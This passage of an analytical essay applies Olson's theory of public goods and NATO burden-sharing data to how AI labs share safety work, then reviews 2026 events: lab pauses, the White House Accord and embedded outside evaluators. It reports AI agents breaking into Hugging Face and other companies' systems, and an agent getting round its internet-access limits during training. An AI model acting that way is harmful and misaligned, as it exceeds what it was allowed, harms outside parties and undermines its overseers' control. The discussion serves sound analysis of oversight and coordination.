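*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. It argues that without regulation, cautious labs adopt new safety methods and slow down, while reckless labs ignore them and speed ahead, so better safety research could leave a more reckless lab in the lead. Protection then becomes a weakest-link good because every lab must use a safety method, even though discovering the method is a best-shot good that needs only one lab.

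The argument relies on the premise that adopting a safety method slows a lab down. A pause clearly does, and months of testing probably do, but not every method does. *Alignment Pretraining* measures this burden, which it calls the "safety tax", by how hard a method is to implement and how much it reduces general abilities. One practical way to classify a disputed method is therefore to train the same model with and without it, then compare the two models' abilities and the work each took.

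- If the tax is close to zero, rivals have little reason to refuse the method, and one lab's research can serve them all.
- If the tax is large, adopting the method is a form of restraint, and its benefit depends on the labs least willing to pay.
- If the model comes out better, the lab has a product improvement that it would have wanted anyway, and whether its rivals benefit depends on whether it publishes.

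The comparison also has to include what the lab does next, because a method that costs nothing to adopt may still let the lab release a stronger model sooner.

Some people would go further and deliberately speed up the capabilities that help with alignment research, so that AI systems can do more of it. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues against this. Handing over the work requires AI systems that are both good at research and trustworthy. The post predicts that trustworthiness will be harder to obtain, while research skill will probably come with more capable models anyway. Researchers could test this by giving successive models alignment problems whose answers they already know. If newer models find the answers but still mislead the people checking them, then alignment research doesn't need more capability, and work to increase it should count as part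 of the race rather than as a contribution to safety.

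## Whether the largest lab carries a disproportionate share

When labs' safety work adds up, as gradual research progress does, Olson's theory also implies which labs will pay for it. In the earlier example, where T units of work cost 5T and are worth a combined 40√T to five labs, the largest lab pays for 2.56 units and the others pay for none.

| Lab's share of the benefit | Units it would buy alone | Net gain alone | Units it buys in the group | Net gain in the group |
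|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.56 | 12.8 | 2.56 | 12.8 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| 15% | 0.36 | 1.8 | 0 | 9.6 |
| 12% | 0.23 | 1.2 | 0 | 7.7 |
| 8% | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.1 |

The largest lab bears the whole cost and gets 40 per cent of the benefit, so it is exploited in Olson's sense. It nets 12.8, the same as it would alone. The other labs get all the gains from the group, and the second lab nets more than the largest.

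The largest lab would do better if it could avoid paying. If the second lab believed that the largest would buy nothing, it would buy 1 unit itself, and the largest would gain 16 at no cost. But the second lab can predict that the largest would then buy 1.56 more units, because they would cost it 7.8 and bring it another 9.6. The total would again be 2.56 units, and the second lab would have spent 5 without increasing it.

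In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) saw the same weakness in the position of the United States within NATO. The United States could hardly threaten to stop defending itself, because it could not undo the result if the Soviet Union took advantage. A large ally also loses more than a small one by withholding its contribution and has less to gain by bargaining, since a small ally can add only a little.

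They thought firms in a market differed from allies, because a firm gains when a competitor goes bankrupt, while an ally loses when another ally falls. A large lab might therefore be more willing than a large country to let its smaller partners suffer. This makes its refusal to contribute to safety more believable if the harm falls mainly on its rivals, but not if a catastrophe would ruin all the labs.

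### Assumptions behind the result

The example assumes that every lab pays the same price for safety work. If the second lab could do the work for 3 a unit while the largest still paid 5, the second lab would buy 2.78 units and the largest would buy none. The burden falls on the lab with the highest ratio of benefit to unit cost. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that countries valued defence so differently that differences in cost would rarely matter. That assumption is weaker for labs of similar size, because one may have a much more experienced safety team.

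The example also leaves out what economists call income effects. A lab that gets safety work for free has more money left, and may spend some of it on more safety work. Olson and Zeckhauser showed that smaller members then usually pay something, though less than their proportional share. Suppose two labs have resources of 100 and 95, each would spend a tenth of its resources on safety if it were alone, and each regards the other's safety work as being as good as its own. Each then keeps nine units for other purposes for every unit of safety work the two labs do together. Both benefit from the same total, so both keep the same amount, 92.4. The larger lab pays 7.6 and the smaller pays 2.6.

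A lab that is only 5 per cent larger pays nearly three times as much, and together the two labs buy 10.3 units, barely more than the larger would have bought alone. If the labs swapped sizes the following year, their payments would swap too, so it is hard to predict which will pay more when they are close in size.

In one special case, members do not cut their own spending when others spend more. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that countries in great danger come close to this case. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as the United States mobilised. Labs that all believed a catastrophe was near might also stop leaving safety work to one another.

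The example also assumes that contributions add up. If safety depended on the weakest contribution, all five labs would do the same small amount of work, as described earlier. Even the lab that gets only 8 per cent of the benefit would do a fifth of the work, so the smaller labs would carry a disproportionate share. The theory therefore predicts opposite patterns for shared research and for something like security against theft.

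### What NATO members spent

Most of the evidence on who pays comes from military alliances. A large ally spends more than a small one because it is richer, so Olson and Zeckhauser tested whether larger allies spent a larger percentage of their income on defence. They ranked 14 NATO members by gross national product in 1964 and by the percentage of it spent on defence. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. It was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level both before and after allowing for income per head. The United States spent 9.0 per cent, Germany 5.5, Denmark 3.3 and Luxembourg 1.7. On these figures, the United States had about 60 per cent of the members' combined income and paid about 71 per cent of their defence spending.

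The result depends heavily on which countries are included, though. Without the United States, the correlation among the other 13 countries falls to 0.36, which could easily be due to chance. Without Portugal, it rises to 0.73. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent of it on defence, more than any other member except the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser mentioned that Portugal was using its forces against an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO.

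*On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) reports that studies of 1950–66 all found that larger allies spent a larger share of their income on defense. From 1967, the correlation was no longer significant, except in 1973. Sandler and Murdoch extended the test to 1988–99 and found no significant correlation in any year.

They attributed the change to a shift in what defence spending bought. Until 1967, NATO relied on the threat of an American nuclear attack, which protected every ally, whoever had paid for the weapons. It then adopted flexible response, which meant answering an attack in proportion and required conventional forces as well. A country's own troops mostly guard its own border, and it can also use them against terrorists or in a territorial dispute. An ally that neglected them might have become the weak point that drew an attack. Defence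 spending therefore brought each ally private benefits that it couldn't get from another ally's spending.

Sandler and Murdoch tested this by estimating each ally's share of the benefits as the average of its shares of NATO's total income, population and exposed borders. In 1990, the Netherlands received an estimated 1.54 per cent of the benefits and paid 1.47 per cent of the cost, while France received 6.39 per cent and paid 8.45. They found no statistically significant difference between benefit shares and cost shares in any year of the 1990s. However, a test on 15 countries can easily miss a real difference, and Sandler and Murdoch weighted income, population and borders equally only because nobody knew the right weights.

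Sandler and Murdoch also predicted that the old pattern would return as NATO turned to peacekeeping and distant crises, which benefit all members and need equipment that only the largest can afford. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found almost no sign of this pattern up to 2009 but some in 2010. Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, found clear evidence that smaller, poorer allies were leaving the burden to larger ones between 2011 and 2017. The prediction came before this evidence, which counts in favour of the explanation.

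Since then, a nearby threat has changed the order again. The Estonian research centre ICDS (2026) lists NATO's estimates for 2026, in which Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia each spend about 5 per cent of national income on defence, Poland spends 4.68 per cent, and the United States spends between 3 and 3.5 per cent. The three Baltic states are among the alliance's smallest economies, and they and Poland all border Russia or its ally Belarus.

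NATO may also be an unusual alliance. In *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, Alley (2021) compared changes in military spending across 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, and found little evidence that members with a small share of their alliance's combined income free ride. Statecraft Lab (2021), the research group where Alley worked, suggests that alliance security may be only partly a public good, or that members bargain over who pays.

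Even a clear correlation between size and spending would not prove that small members free ride. As European governments have often pointed out, much American defence spending serves interests outside Europe. A large AI lab could likewise have its own reasons to spend more on safety, since it has more products to test and more customers to protect. It might spend a larger share of its income on safety than a small lab even if neither considered what the other was spending.

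### Private benefits in the labs' case

Private benefits change the five-lab example a great deal. Suppose each lab gets its share of the common benefit and also earns 6√t from the t units of safety work it does itself, perhaps because customers prefer a careful supplier. Each lab then adds work until its private and common benefits from one more unit together equal the unit's cost of 5.

| Lab's share of the common benefit | Share of the cost, no private benefit | Units it buys, with private benefit | Share of the cost, with private benefit |
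|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 3.1 | 54% |
| 25% | 0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| 15% | 0 | 0.6 | 11% |
| 12% | 0 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 8% | 0 | 0.5 | 8% |

The largest lab still contributes more than its share, but by a much smaller margin, and the smallest contributes almost exactly its share. Together the labs provide 5.9 units of safety instead of 2.56.

Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies that distrust each other may build larger forces than allies that get along, because each wants protection from the others as well as from the common enemy. Rivalry between labs could similarly increase the safety work that customers can see. Tsoy finds that competing firms that build products on an AI model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits, because each gains partly by taking business from the others.

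Private benefits steer labs towards the safety work that produces them. A business customer can tell whether a model gives bad legal advice or leaks data, but has much less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of a catastrophe that would affect everyone equally. One would therefore expect labs of all sizes to do a good deal of work on everyday failures, and to leave work on catastrophic risks mostly to whichever lab values it most.

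### Punishment in privileged groups

When one member of a group gains enough to contribute alone, the others might still contribute if members can punish those who don't. Reuben and Riedl (2008) tested this in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* with 81 people in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, everyone received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. In ordinary groups, each token in the fund paid every member half a token, so members lost by contributing. In privileged groups, one member received 1.5 tokens instead and therefore profited from every token they contributed. In some groups, members could also see what each had given and punish another member by spending one token to take away three.

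| Average tokens given per round | Ordinary groups | Privileged groups |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group, no punishment | 12.6 | 26.0 |
| Whole group, with punishment | 47.2 | 37.1 |
| Each low-benefit member, no punishment | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Each low-benefit member, with punishment | 15.7 | 9.3 |
| High-benefit member, no punishment | no such member | 17.0 |
| High-benefit member, with punishment | no such member | 18.4 |

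Without punishment, privileged groups gave twice as much as ordinary ones. With punishment, ordinary groups gave more on average, although with only six groups of each kind the difference in totals could be due to chance. Low-benefit members gave 15.7 in ordinary groups and 9.3 in privileged ones, a statistically significant difference.

Reuben and Riedl trace this to how members punished and how they responded to punishment. Low-benefit members punished people who gave less than they did. High-benefit members spared those who gave everything, but otherwise their punishments depended little on how much each person had given. Low-benefit members who were punished for giving nothing then raised their contributions about half as much as they would have in an ordinary group. In the early rounds, low-benefit members also punished the high-benefit member, apparently just for being favoured.

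The high-benefit member gained by giving all 20 tokens whatever the others did, yet without punishment it gave only 17, and it gave less after rounds in which the others had given little. It seems to have held back to put pressure on them, even though this reduced its own earnings. In the last round the group gave about 20 tokens in total, as one would expect if the high-benefit member gave all of its tokens and the others gave none.

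By Olson's definition, the large member was not exploited very much. It received 60 per cent of the benefit from each token and paid 65 per cent of the cost without punishment and 50 per cent with it. The small members gave more than self-interest required, at least until the end.

The players were anonymous and had little money at stake, so the numbers are weak evidence about companies. The players' reaction to punishment may apply better to labs. If the lab with most to gain from safety criticises a smaller rival for neglecting it, the rival can easily see this as the leader protecting its own position. Pressure from another small lab might work better.

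### Ranking the labs

Repeating the NATO test on AI labs would require knowing each lab's size and the share of its resources that it spends on safety. Size depends on the measure used. Google and Meta are the largest companies, but their revenue and market value cover all their businesses, and a ranking by computing power would have to separate what a company uses for frontier models from what it uses for everything else.

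Safety effort is even harder to measure. Staff numbers depend on whom a company calls a safety researcher. The computing power a lab sets aside for safety is a closer measure of what it gives up, but the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Counts of published papers leave out unpublished work, although they may be the best measure of what a lab provides to its rivals. An evaluation report shows that a lab ran certain tests, but not how much it spent on them or whether it would have held back a model that failed.

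Independent ratings combine several of these measures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the existential safety scores from the summer 2025 AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The scores cover a company's strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, its internal monitoring, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. A score of 1.0 is a D.

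| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | D |
| Google DeepMind | 0.77 | D− |
| OpenAI | 0.67 | F |
| Meta | 0.33 | F |
| xAI | 0.23 | F |
| Zhipu AI | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0 | F |

The safety scores of the five American companies do not follow the order of their size, and the correlation between the two depends heavily on how size is measured. Ranking the companies by total 2025 revenue (Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI) gives a rank correlation with the safety scores of 0.3. Ranking them by sales of AI models alone, with a guessed order of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, gives 0.6. Neither is statistically significant, because with five labs the correlation must be at least 0.9, which allows the two rankings to differ by at most one swap between neighbours.

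The scores are also a poor proxy for spending. They are more than a year old and reflect the judgement of an organisation with strong views on the subject. They rest partly on what companies say about their plans, so a company that worked on safety quietly would score badly. They also do not adjust for resources, so Google could match Anthropic's score while spending a much smaller fraction of its income. This should make large companies look better than they would in Olson and Zeckhauser's test, but Google still came second.

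### What else could explain the effort

The timing is more informative than the correlation. When Anthropic received the highest score, its revenue was a small fraction of what it is now, so its relatively high effort came before most of its growth. A defender of Olson's theory could reply that a company's stake includes its expected growth, but investors already expected a great deal from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

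Founding mission fits Anthropic's case better. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up a company whose stated purpose was safety. But OpenAI also began with a public mission, as a non-profit meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and it scored below Google, which was not founded with such a mission. A mission may matter only while the people who hold it run the company and are able to act on it.

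Customer demand for trustworthy products is another possible explanation, since Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. It is easier to check against the index, which also has a category for current harms, such as toxic output and careless handling of user data. A lab that sells to businesses should stand out only in that category if customers drive its safety work, and in existential safety as well if its mission does. No company got more than a D for existential safety, roughly what one would expect if customers pay for little of that work.

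Pressure from regulators probably doesn't explain the differences among the American labs, which sell similar products in many of the same countries. It might explain a link between size and safety effort, if one appeared, because governments watch a large, well-known company more closely and it loses more from a ban. Such a company might do more safety work as it grew without providing anything for its rivals.

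Tracking individual labs over time would separate these explanations better than comparing five labs once. Anthropic's revenue has grown many times over since 2025. If stake drives effort, its spending on catastrophic risks should have grown at least as fast as its revenue, while smaller labs' spending should have lagged. If mission drives effort, the share spent on these risks might stay the same or shrink as commercial staff outnumber the founders' circle. If customers drive effort, most of the growth should be in work they can see.

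### When the richest lab does not have the best model

Olson and Zeckhauser defined the "large" member of a group as the one that places the highest absolute value on the good, not the one with the highest income. They said that of two equally rich countries, the one more worried about the enemy would pay more than its share. On that definition, a small lab with a strong safety mission could be the large member of the group. But the theory then fits any outcome, because one can always say that whoever contributed the most must have cared the most. Olson and Zeckhauser avoided this problem by using national income, which they could measure without looking at defence spending. Nobody has an equally good measure of how much each lab values safety.

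A lab's technical lead is distinct from its wealth and its concern for safety. Like a country on an exposed border, a leading lab meets new dangers first, and in its own systems. It can also study them more cheaply because it already has the model that other labs are still trying to build. The richest lab may have more to lose but be unable to do this work as cheaply.

Suppose the lab with 40 per cent of the benefit trails the frontier and would have to pay 10 for each unit of safety work on the newest systems, while the leader, with 25 per cent, would pay 5. On its own, the trailing lab would buy only 0.64 units, and the leader would buy 1. So the leader, despite its smaller share of the benefit, pays for all the work and nets 5, while the trailing lab pays nothing and nets 16. The group gets 1 unit instead of the 2.56 it would get if the lab with the largest share were also the leader.

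If the richer lab paid the leader 7.8 to do another 1.56 units of work, its own benefit would rise by 9.6, leaving it 1.8 better off. Google, which already owns part of Anthropic, could do something like this. Between two labs without such a tie, the bargain could easily fail. The richer lab would not pay if the extra work made the leader's model more attractive and moved business worth more than 1.8 away from the richer lab.

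## Whether voluntary commitments between labs have held

A lab's promises are easier to test than its spending, because one can usually date a promise and see what came just before it. In Olson's intermediate group, a member contributes because it sees others contributing and expects them to stop if it stops. A lab may instead act because something has gone wrong in its own systems or because a government is pressing it, in which case it might have done the same without rivals. Only a step that responds to a rival's conduct is evidence for Olson's mechanism.

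### Promises before the summer of 2026

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a promise similar in form to this mechanism. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" is close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, the company will stop competing with it and start assisting it. But as Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, the charter does not define such a project. It gives only a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival qualified, and it has never named one.

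In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supports safety research, works out good practice and shares findings with governments. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Membership doesn't limit what a company may train, so members have had few commitments to break.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, saying which risks it would consider intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit. By then xAI had only a draft, and Mistral, in France, and Zhipu, in China, had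 published nothing comparable. The rush at the deadline suggests that the companies were responding more to the governments that ran the summits than to one another. Keeping the commitments is also harder than publishing a framework. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 allows it to continue development in a close race with a careless rival, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul wording.

Labs have also let outsiders test their models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models, and Felstead thinks fear of the competition authorities may have kept them from going further. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a deeper exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents that work inside the companies. Each company may have agreed more readily because the others had, since it would not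 be the only one with its faults exposed. Neither exercise committed a lab to hold back a model.

### The pauses

The clearest cases of labs slowing down came after their own systems had done damage. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had also hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI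 CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

In September OpenAI paused again, this time more broadly. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to what its own agents had done. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

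OpenAI restarted its large run in August, three days before Anthropic announced its own pause, and said of the September pause that it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Neither decision depended on what a rival did. In the models of conditional pacing, by contrast, a lab stays slow because the others have also slowed down, and speeds up because one of them has sped up.

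The pauses show that a lab will sometimes stop alone, even in a close race. The sole-provider test explains this fairly well. The danger of an agent escaping its test environment comes from the lab's own models, so stopping removes most of it, and the lab itself faces the lawsuits and embarrassment. The burden of pausing was also limited, at least in August, when OpenAI's pause lasted weeks and covered only part of its training.

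OpenAI set no end date for the September pause. In November it agreed to let Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, assess its models throughout training, so it had presumably resumed training by then or expected to soon.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace on 12 September. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it came after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about AI's threat to human existence. He promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that he also proposed that the industry coordinate on pace and that countries cooperate, but that Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

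Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised to admit evaluators as well, with "employee-like access" to internal systems. Fudenberg and Koh note that Hassabis and Musk also voiced support for pacing. By 24 September, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Their appeal to the government is some evidence that they did not expect the labs to manage pacing alone.

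Altman's promise is the best evidence in the record for Olson's mechanism, because he made it in direct response to a rival's move. It is still weak evidence for restraint. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and OpenAI would have looked bad if it had refused while the Hugging Face attack was fresh in the public mind. Labs that compete for a reputation for care have a private reason to copy each other's visible precautions, as they would copy a popular product feature. Anthropic also did not make its own promise conditional on OpenAI's or say how it would respond if OpenAI fell short. Cooperation in an intermediate group depends on members expecting such a response.

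Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed with the call for a slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied the industry did not need one and cited Meta's decision to delay its own model. If every lab stopped whenever its own model looked dangerous, the labs would have less to coordinate. That is plausible for faults that a lab can find in its own models and that would hurt it first. But it does not address Amodei's concern that the labs together are moving faster than safety research. Each lab could judge its own model acceptable while the whole group got further ahead of what anyone knew how to control.

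### The White House Accord

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the six develop large general-purpose models, and Nvidia makes the chips that most labs use. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

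- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and receives the reports.

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Gold and Talcott (2026) raised the question of enforcement on the day of the signing, in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*. The Accord provides for no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two companies could both comply while checking very different things.

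Government played a larger part in this step than rivals did. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the White House had met the leading AI companies in early August to settle confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. The summer's incidents gave both sides another reason to act. The Accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies that help write a voluntary standard have some chance of shaping the law that follows. Olson found this sort of cooperation among American trade associations. Zuckerberg, who had seen no need for a common slowdown two weeks earlier, welcomed the Accord as "a significant positive step".

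If the signatories keep their commitments because of the threat of a law, that threat was weak that autumn. CNBC reported in October that Trump had praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let it continue.

The administration has nonetheless followed up. Its AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met the six signatories to set deadlines, which the Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. None of these deadlines had passed when the companies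 agreed to them, so nobody could yet say that a signatory had broken the Accord. Outsiders can at least check whether a company hires an auditor on time.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic acted on its promise within five weeks, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio, in the lowest, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

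OpenAI took nine weeks to name its assessors. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's terms, which appear in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and its other statements, are the easiest to compare with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
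|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six staff, for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk |
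| Publication | Anthropic cannot block it | Two reports; OpenAI cannot seek a cut just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the lab may ask to remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Right to explain what is missing | Yes | Yes |

Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

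The other three assessors at OpenAI have narrower jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a research non-profit, has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this last arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

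Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

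The criticism seems fair as far as the pledge goes, since an employee can ordinarily talk to colleagues without asking permission. Commentators disagree about why OpenAI acted. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says political pressure forced the company to act, while Mowshowitz says nobody was forcing it. OpenAI's statement that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the Accord does not settle the matter. Mowshowitz noticed that the company mentioned the Accord but not Altman's pledge, and he suspects it is retreating from the stronger promise to the weaker one. The Accord requires only that an outside evaluator assess a company's controls, a requirement that OpenAI's programme plausibly meets. A common minimum may therefore have made it easier for a lab to do less than it had promised in response to its rival.

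Anthropic did not penalize OpenAI for the shortfall. Withdrawing METR's access would not have hurt OpenAI, and Anthropic had good reasons of its own to keep giving METR access, since it was about to sell shares to the public.

### What a lab can see of its rivals

Anyone can pay to use and test a lab's released models, but its internal models are hidden from the public. Fudenberg and Koh cite METR's work on this gap. In a recent example, the public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI had built GPT-6.1 Astra and set it aside.

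Evaluators could narrow the gap, but their present work is not designed to measure how fast labs are developing models. OpenAI's first assessments cover the alignment of its models and the safeguards around them. A report might show that a model tried to evade its monitors, but not how capable the model was, how much computing power it used or when its successor would be ready. Anthropic says it gives evaluators deep access partly because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, and it cites computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. A rival would need that information to tell whether Anthropic was holding back.

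Apollo's findings may also arrive too late, since its pilot lasts four months and OpenAI can then request redactions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can survive months to years of secrecy, depending on the hazard. Occasional reports might therefore be enough if the danger is clearly high, but too slow if the labs are only just persuaded that pacing is worthwhile.

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it assessed Google and Meta earlier in the year, so it probably knows more about how the labs compare than any of them does. It could in principle certify, without revealing any lab's secrets, that each was keeping to an agreed limit, much as an accountant certifies a company's books. But the labs would first have to agree on a limit, and none of their commitments so far contains one.

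The most useful disclosure may be OpenAI's later release of data on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz calls an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so these figures give a rough idea of how fast a lab is improving. If every lab regularly published them for internal as well as released models, rivals would learn more about each other's pace than they are likely to from the alignment reports.

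### Penalties short of law

If labs cannot easily punish one another by resuming the race, other people might still penalize carelessness. Olson counted social pressure among his selective incentives and thought it worked mainly in small groups, where people know one another.

Skilled researchers are scarce and can move between labs, so losing them hurts a lab. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and he soon joined Anthropic. Felstead quotes another safety researcher who left a few months later and warned that even a responsible lab is pushed to speed up when others cut corners. The departures from Anthropic before Amodei's essay suggest that staff can influence what a lab promises, although CNBC establishes only that the departures came first.

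In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, and the restrictions on talking to OpenAI's staff make this more serious.

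There is little sign that customers or investors punished labs for the summer's incidents. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, kept growing quickly in October and listed its shares the next month. Nobody can observe whether its growth and listing would have gone better without the incidents. But a lab deciding how careful to be next year would not learn from this that carelessness is ruinous. Customers may also have seen little to gain from switching between OpenAI and Anthropic, since both had had such incidents.

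An insurer could penalize a careless lab by charging it more, without any agreement between labs. But to know which labs were careless, it would need the same inside information that rivals lack. Insurance is also least useful for the worst cases, because a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt any insurer.

A damaging public report would also be a selective incentive, if evaluators can afford to write one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the unsolved problem was who would pay for their work. Part of Anthropic's answer is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator still depends on the lab for future access. Apollo can impose a modest penalty, which OpenAI accepted voluntarily, by disclosing when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

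The heaviest penalty aimed at a single lab has come from a government. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Such a lawsuit gives a lab reason to keep its agents contained but much less reason to slow down, because a lab can race without causing an incident that would get it sued.

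### Whether labs may lawfully agree on pace

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Felstead thinks a joint pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily treat it as an agreement to restrict output, a standard example of what the Act prohibits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection by ensuring that courts weigh its benefits and by limiting damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Labs therefore run less legal risk when they share tests and incident reports than when they agree to train more slowly. A lab that pauses on its own makes no agreement, and the same should hold for a lab that slows because it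 sees a rival slowing, as long as the two have not arranged it. The law thus leaves the most room for the tacit coordination Olson described, but hidden models hinder that kind of coordination most. Felstead suggests that Congress could permit joint limits tied to specific dangers and open to review, or that the Department of Justice could assess a proposal before the labs act on it. The signatories of the White House Accord avoided the antitrust problem by making no commitments about the speed of development, which is also why Gan does not expect the Accord to slow them.

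## What the entry of new labs does to cooperation

The White House Accord binds only the six companies that signed it, so a company that reaches the frontier next year will owe nothing under it or under any informal understanding among labs that already watch one another. Olson expected a group to serve its members worse as it grew. Whether this holds for AI labs depends on how a new lab affects the amount the leader has to lose, the ease with which labs can see one another's conduct, and the number of places an accident can start.

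### The leader's stake

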